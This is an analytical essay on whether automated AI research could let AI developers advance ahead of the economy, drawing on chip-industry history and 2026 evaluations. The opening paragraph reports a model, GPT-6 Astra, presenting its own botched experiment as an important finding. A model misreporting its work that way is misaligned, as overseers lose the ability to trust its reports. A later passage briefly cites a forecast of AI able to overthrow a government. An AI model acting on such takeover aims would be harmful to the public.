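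*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models scored 65 percent on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may have earned the easier points, so the score does not mean they were 65 percent of the way to doing the job. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

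*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and again none met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and keep their first attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's capabilities index. This gap is a reason for caution about METR's assessment, which relies publicly on a version of the same index.

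Epoch's test also has limits. Epoch studies AI and does not build models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic. It tested public models, and developers have stronger ones in-house. A score based on finished work is also a poor measure of how useful a model is to a person who checks and repairs its output. Epoch found that even checking and repair were unnecessary for one basic charting task, which it dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now automates part of that work.

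These results are more consistent with METR's findings than they first appear. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Models can speed up a research team a great deal without being able to do the whole job, just as design software sped up chip engineers without replacing them. This evidence suggests that the feedback loop is stronger in AI research than it was in chip-making, but that it still depends on people.

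### Likenesses and differences

| | Chip-making | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Source of research effort | People, 18 times as many in 2014 as in 1971 | People with AI assistants; AI alone, if the forecasts are right |
| Gain from doubling accumulated research | About 32-fold in transistors per chip | Probably more than 2-fold in efficiency if only researchers count; possibly less if computing does too |
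| Help from the technology itself | Chip designers' output up 23-fold in 11 years, mostly through reusing old designs | Researchers' output up perhaps 4- to 12-fold, from indirect estimates and staff reports |
| Change in overall pace | 1.5 times as fast from the mid-1990s, then steady, then slower | About twice as fast at Anthropic since late 2025, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What else the research needs | Factories and printing equipment | Computing for experiments, and time for training |
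| Quality of the evidence | Decades of public data on transistors and spending | About a year of data on one company, much of it secret |

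## Whether AI developers could advance far ahead of the rest of the economy

Claim 2 was that progress in a producing sector can be transformative before the technology spreads to the sector that uses it. Computer and chip makers are a poor precedent for this because outsiders paid for their progress at every stage. AI developers also depend on outsiders for money, chips and electricity. Automating their research would remove some of that dependence, and the dispute over claim 2 is partly about how much it would remove.

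### Who paid for the chip industry

Integrated circuits, or chips, had almost no private buyers at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, credits two government decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them in 1962 for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them soon afterward for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. The Computer History Museum notes that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer by 1965.

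| Sales of integrated circuits, millions of dollars | Total | To the federal government | To everyone else | Government share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37 |

The government kept buying more each year, but private demand grew faster once the chips became cheaper and more reliable. EEJournal reports that the MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer paid Fairchild $43.50 each for 100 chips in February 1962 and $29.10 each for 200 in April, though part of that drop may be a discount for the bigger order. Military buyers also paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private ones in the middle and late 1950s, and they made payments while work was in progress, which reduced the manufacturers' risk.

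Government money paid for few of the inventions. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit without it, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies that hoped to supply the military. Noyce was an executive at Fairchild, one of those companies, so he may have overstated the policy's effect. Slomovic describes another view, in which the industry would have arisen anyway and the government sped it up by a few years at best. Even on that view, the industry would have needed other large buyers, such as the telephone system and computer makers.

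By the years of the Solow paradox, most semiconductor sales were to private buyers. The government's share had fallen from 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973. Computer makers became the most important customers, accounting for almost 60 percent of the chips used in the United States in 1990–94, according to Oliner and Sichel. Chip makers therefore relied on computer makers, and through them on the businesses that bought computers.

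Those businesses kept buying. Chip makers' output rose from 0.3 percent of nonfarm business output in 1974–90 to 0.9 percent in 1996–99. Nonfarm business output was about $7 trillion, so the later share was worth roughly $60 billion a year, compared with semiconductor sales of $4.6 billion in 1977. The two dollar figures come from different sources and aren't adjusted for inflation, but sales clearly grew several times over.

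Chip makers needed large sales to pay for new factories. In the late 1980s a modern memory-chip factory cost about $200 million, and chip makers typically invested 15 to 20 percent of their sales. At 20 percent, a company needed $1 billion of sales to build one such factory a year, more than Intel's 1985 sales of $900 million. Some companies got capital by selling themselves to larger ones. Fairchild, for example, was bought in 1979 by Schlumberger, an oil services company.

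For about two decades, the computing boom outpaced its customers' measured productivity, but their spending on computers kept up with it. The boom is therefore not a precedent for AI developers advancing on their own.

### What AI developers take from outside

AI developers depend partly on sales, as chip makers did, but much more on investors' expectations. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its plan. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. At $12.5 billion in revenue a quarter, the company was spending roughly two dollars for every dollar it took in.

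Anthropic is in better financial shape, despite the net loss of $80.7 billion in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's stock, which forced it to revalue notes that had in effect already turned into shares. The company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its public offering in November raised another $81 billion.

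That makes about $212 billion, far less than Anthropic has promised to spend. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business. The two figures probably cover different contracts. The $212 billion would cover about a quarter of the larger figure or about half of the smaller one, and the rest has to come from future sales or new investors.

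Investors now play something like the Air Force's role in 1962, paying for the technology before ordinary sales can. But the Air Force needed the chips for its missiles regardless of semiconductor companies' share prices, whereas investors want profits and can quickly withdraw their support if they change their minds. Landymore reports that OpenAI has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. At the latest quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last OpenAI about four and a half months.

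AI developers also depend on outsiders for hardware. Carollo and colleagues write that AI companies buy or lease much of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment, computing and energy use can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a break in the trend include shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and substantial automation of research. Most of these would slow AI developers down because outsiders stopped supplying something, but automation of research could make developers need outsiders less.

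### What an automated laboratory would still need

Suppose AI systems did all of a developer's research.

| What the developer needs | Who supplies it now | Whether automated research removes the need |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | The labor market | Yes, by assumption |
| Computers already installed | The developer and cloud companies | No, because the AI researchers run on them |
| Electricity | Power companies and on-site generators | No |
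| More chips and data centers | Chip makers, builders and lenders | Only while better software can make up for fixed hardware |
| Money | Customers and investors | Only while the developer's savings last |

The last two rows show how long a developer could run on its savings. OpenAI's costs are about $26 billion a quarter, or $104 billion a year. Anthropic's $212 billion would cover costs of that size for two years with no sales. In the earlier example of software improving on fixed hardware, ten doublings took 1.7 years when the returns to software research, *r*, were 2, and 12.3 years when *r* was 0.8. A rich developer could therefore finance a fast research loop from its savings but would need customers or investors to finance a slow one.

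This calculation is rough. OpenAI's costs include serving customers, which a developer that stopped selling would not have to pay for, so its money might last longer. But suppliers would still expect payment on their contracts, and cloud companies might not keep renting computers to a firm with no income.

A developer might speed up its research by selling less, because serving customers and running experiments use the same computers. If half of its processors served customers, ending sales would double the computing available for research, but only once, and the developer would lose all of its revenue. More likely, it would keep selling older models while using its best ones internally.

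Investors may be willing to fund AI research that is mainly for the developer's own use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the company's core business plan, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. People who bought the shares have in effect agreed to fund such research.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most work on explosive growth ignores the constraints of running an AI company. These constraints make it less plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the economy for a decade. They are much weaker evidence against a company doing so for a year or two, the period that the forecasters who worry most about this have in mind.

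### The argument that research comes first

The AI Futures Project, which has forecast fully automated AI research in 2027, is among those who think AI developers could advance far ahead of the rest of the economy. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had argued years earlier that economic statistics might give no warning of such a change. His four-step argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts from the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

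1. Faster economic growth would be an effect of more capable AI, and so would an AI-caused point of no return.
2. The capabilities that cause one may differ from those that cause the other.
3. Each effect follows its cause after a delay, and the delays may differ too.
4. There is therefore no good reason to expect the two to arrive together, and the point of no return could come years before faster growth.

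Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on cost or delay. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction, but speeding up the whole economy would require AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Faster growth might also require developing new products, building new factories and beating established competitors, which could take longer than a political or military takeover. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves.

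The scenario closest to claim 2 is a research "sonic boom", in which AI improves research tools so quickly that far more powerful systems exist by the time the early ones have affected growth. Suppose a new capability takes three years to show up in GDP. If AI doubles in ability every year, the systems in the laboratory are 8 times as capable as those reflected in the latest statistics. If it doubles every two months, they are about 260,000 times as capable. Capability can't really be multiplied like this, but the example shows that the same delay can hide a much larger gap when progress is faster.

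In a report for Open Philanthropy, a research funder, Tom Davidson similarly separates what AI can do from how much it is used. He examines how long AI would take to go from having a huge impact to being able to "readily perform" all cognitive tasks, whether or not firms were using it for them.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. The example shows that a technology can have vast consequences before it raises measured growth, but not that it can have them before people adopt it, because European ships and guns were in use all over the world by 1700.

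Computer makers progressed quickly, but their progress had no transformative effects until other industries used computers, and few even then. This is the opposite of a scenario in which AI developers' progress has transformative effects before the rest of the economy adopts AI. Someone who expects AI to speed up research first can use the computing case to explain why flat productivity statistics are not reassuring, but it doesn't help show that a boom confined to AI companies would matter to anyone else.

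In 2020, Kokotajlo also accepted that faster growth might come years before the point of no return. He claimed only that the two are loosely connected, so the case for 2027 depends on newer evidence, mostly the measured acceleration at Anthropic.

### The argument that ordinary work comes first

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, take the opposite view, partly because organized research has added little to growth. By their figures, private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Including publicly funded research roughly doubles that to 0.4, about a fifth of the 1.9 percent annual growth in labor productivity. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labor as on research labor. They conclude that most of the money to be made from AI is in ordinary work.

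This is probably right about where revenue will come from. It is a weaker guide to which job AI will take over first, because AI developers could use an automated AI researcher themselves, without having to find a buyer. Erdil and Barnett also accept that a technology that could automate all research, but nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

They also argue that research is not mostly abstract reasoning, so AI will replace researchers late. They went through 14 tasks that a survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only 6 needed abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. This argument fits AI research poorly because AI experiments run on computers. It does apply in one respect, since AI researchers have to manage long, untidy projects, which today's models still do badly, as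 Epoch's tests on its own staff's work showed.

The computing case partly supports this side. Even in 1973–95, using information technology added more to productivity growth than producing it did. Customers also paid for the next generation of chips. But chips improved for decades without anything like the waves of automation that Erdil and Barnett expect to see first.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since emphasized a different issue. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was whether AI could speed up its own research by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data. Erdil put the chance of this at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. On this view, the order in which AI takes over jobs matters less, because even fully automated research would soon be limited by how many experiments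 it could run.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different argument for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades because people and organizations change slowly. Computing is a natural example for them, as it was for Paul David. But if methods and adoption move at different speeds, we should expect a gap between AI developers and everyone else. They disagree with claim 2 only because they think the gap would not matter much until adoption closed it.

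The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe that adoption might be even slower than it was for computers because AI's work has to be checked. A spreadsheet did arithmetic reliably, while AI produces drafts that may be wrong in plausible ways. Frey calls this need for checking the "verification tax". In one case, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing fabricated citations, which the opposing lawyers noticed.

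Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a brief. AI can draft it in minutes, but a lawyer needs six hours to check the draft, so the firm saves about four hours. A model that drafts twice as fast would save almost no more time. Saving more would require a model that makes fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are easier to find.

Frey's argument gives reason to expect slow adoption, but also to expect AI developers to pull ahead. The tax is low where errors do little harm and results are easy to test. Much AI research is like that, because a program can measure whether a new training method gives a better score for the same computing. If so, the AI industry would gain more from AI than a law firm would, at least for a while.

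The evidence from 2026 leans slightly toward research moving first. METR found Anthropic's progress running at about twice its earlier pace, while Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on the labor market. But much of what AI now does for AI developers is programming, which is also one of the jobs in which other firms have adopted AI most readily. One side predicts full automation of research and the other predicts very broad automation of everything else, and neither has happened yet.

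### Why computers could not do their buyers' work

A computer company that got better at making computers did not get better at banking or law. Its customers could buy cheaper computers, but computers were only one of the things they needed. A law firm might spend 60 percent of its budget on wages, 1 percent on computers and 39 percent on everything else. If computers became free, its costs would fall by 1 percent. If AI could do half of the staff's work for almost nothing, its costs would fall by about 30 percent.

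Progress in AI research could have this larger effect because it improves systems that can write, plan, program and weigh evidence. Better training methods may also work for new kinds of tasks, and an AI that is good at research might design the robots or software that other industries lack. In chip-making, by contrast, expertise in printing smaller transistors was useful only for making chips.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much would transfer. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How Far Are We from Recursive Self-Improvement?"), reports a conversation among three AI researchers who thought it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years, but who saw obstacles beyond that.

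Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might excel at every test and still face a lasting "sim-to-real gap" between its training and the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies need large teams for the last stage of training because people have to decide how a model should behave in many different situations. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, distinguished research with a measurable goal from research whose goal has yet to be found. O'Neill's example of the second kind was the decision to train a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, made when a leading laboratory was trying to reach intelligence through games. Optimizing the games approach would not have led to next-word prediction.

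Of these obstacles, O'Neill's would limit AI research itself, so AI developers would not get far ahead. Under Millidge's, they could get ahead, but the results would stay inside the laboratory. That outcome would closely resemble computing, with rapid progress in one sector and a modest payoff elsewhere.

Models' difficulty learning on the job is another obstacle. Patel thinks current models are less productive at real work than their test results suggest because they lack basic learning abilities. O'Neill reported that models given hundreds of small updates for one customer's tasks start to lose general skills. Kokotajlo expects such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once research is automated, because researchers, human or AI, would be working on them much faster. This is plausible if a better algorithm can fix the weakness, but less so if models lack experience of how a particular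 hospital or construction site works, which research inside a data center would not provide.

The two readings of claim 2 also require different amounts of transfer. If the claim is that wider transformation would follow soon, AI has to be good at a great many jobs, probably including physical ones. If the claim is only that AI companies could do something with enormous consequences, a few abilities might be enough. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes an argument of the second kind by Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He gives a one in three chance that AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. A system could do that without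 knowing how to run a hospital. It might need skill at hacking, strategy and persuasion, some of which it could practice against software or copies of itself.

This makes the narrow reading easier to defend than the broad one. It also moves the argument far from the history of computing, because no computer company ever gained such abilities from its own products.

### Observations that would separate the two views

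Whether an intelligence explosion happens before 2029 would only partly settle the disagreement between Erdil, who puts the chance at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo, who puts it at more than 50 percent. Suppose someone gives the two views equal weight today and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 percent. If no explosion happens by 2029, that person should give Erdil's view a weight of about 62 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.3). If one does, they should give Kokotajlo's about 71 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Earlier and more specific signs would be more useful.

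| What to watch | If research comes first | If ordinary work comes first, or alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI companies stop needing researchers while employment elsewhere looks normal | Many office jobs disappear while companies still need researchers |
| Developers' computers | A growing share runs research, and the best models stay in-house | A growing share serves customers |
| Sales | Progress speeds up even when sales are flat | Sales and progress rise and fall together |
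| A shortage of chips or money | Progress hardly slows | Progress slows within a year or so |
| New skills | Models trained mainly on code and research also get better at unrelated work | Each kind of work needs its own data and practice |

OpenAI may be an early test of two of these, since its sales have stalled and it is having trouble raising money. If its models keep improving as fast as Anthropic's over the next year, that would be evidence that a developer can advance even when outside support stops growing. The test is imperfect because Landymore's sources blame the flat sales largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, so slower progress may have caused the financial trouble.

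Chip makers needed new equipment for each generation of chips, so they could not have kept advancing through an equipment shortage. A period when the supply of AI chips stopped growing would show how long AI developers could keep improving through software alone.

Erdil, whose median estimate for the full automation of work is 2040, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, expects superintelligence in 2027. An AI that could play thousands of games it had never practiced would be good evidence that skills transfer. If developers had to train it on each type of game separately, the result would fit the view that AI has to learn each industry's work inside that industry.
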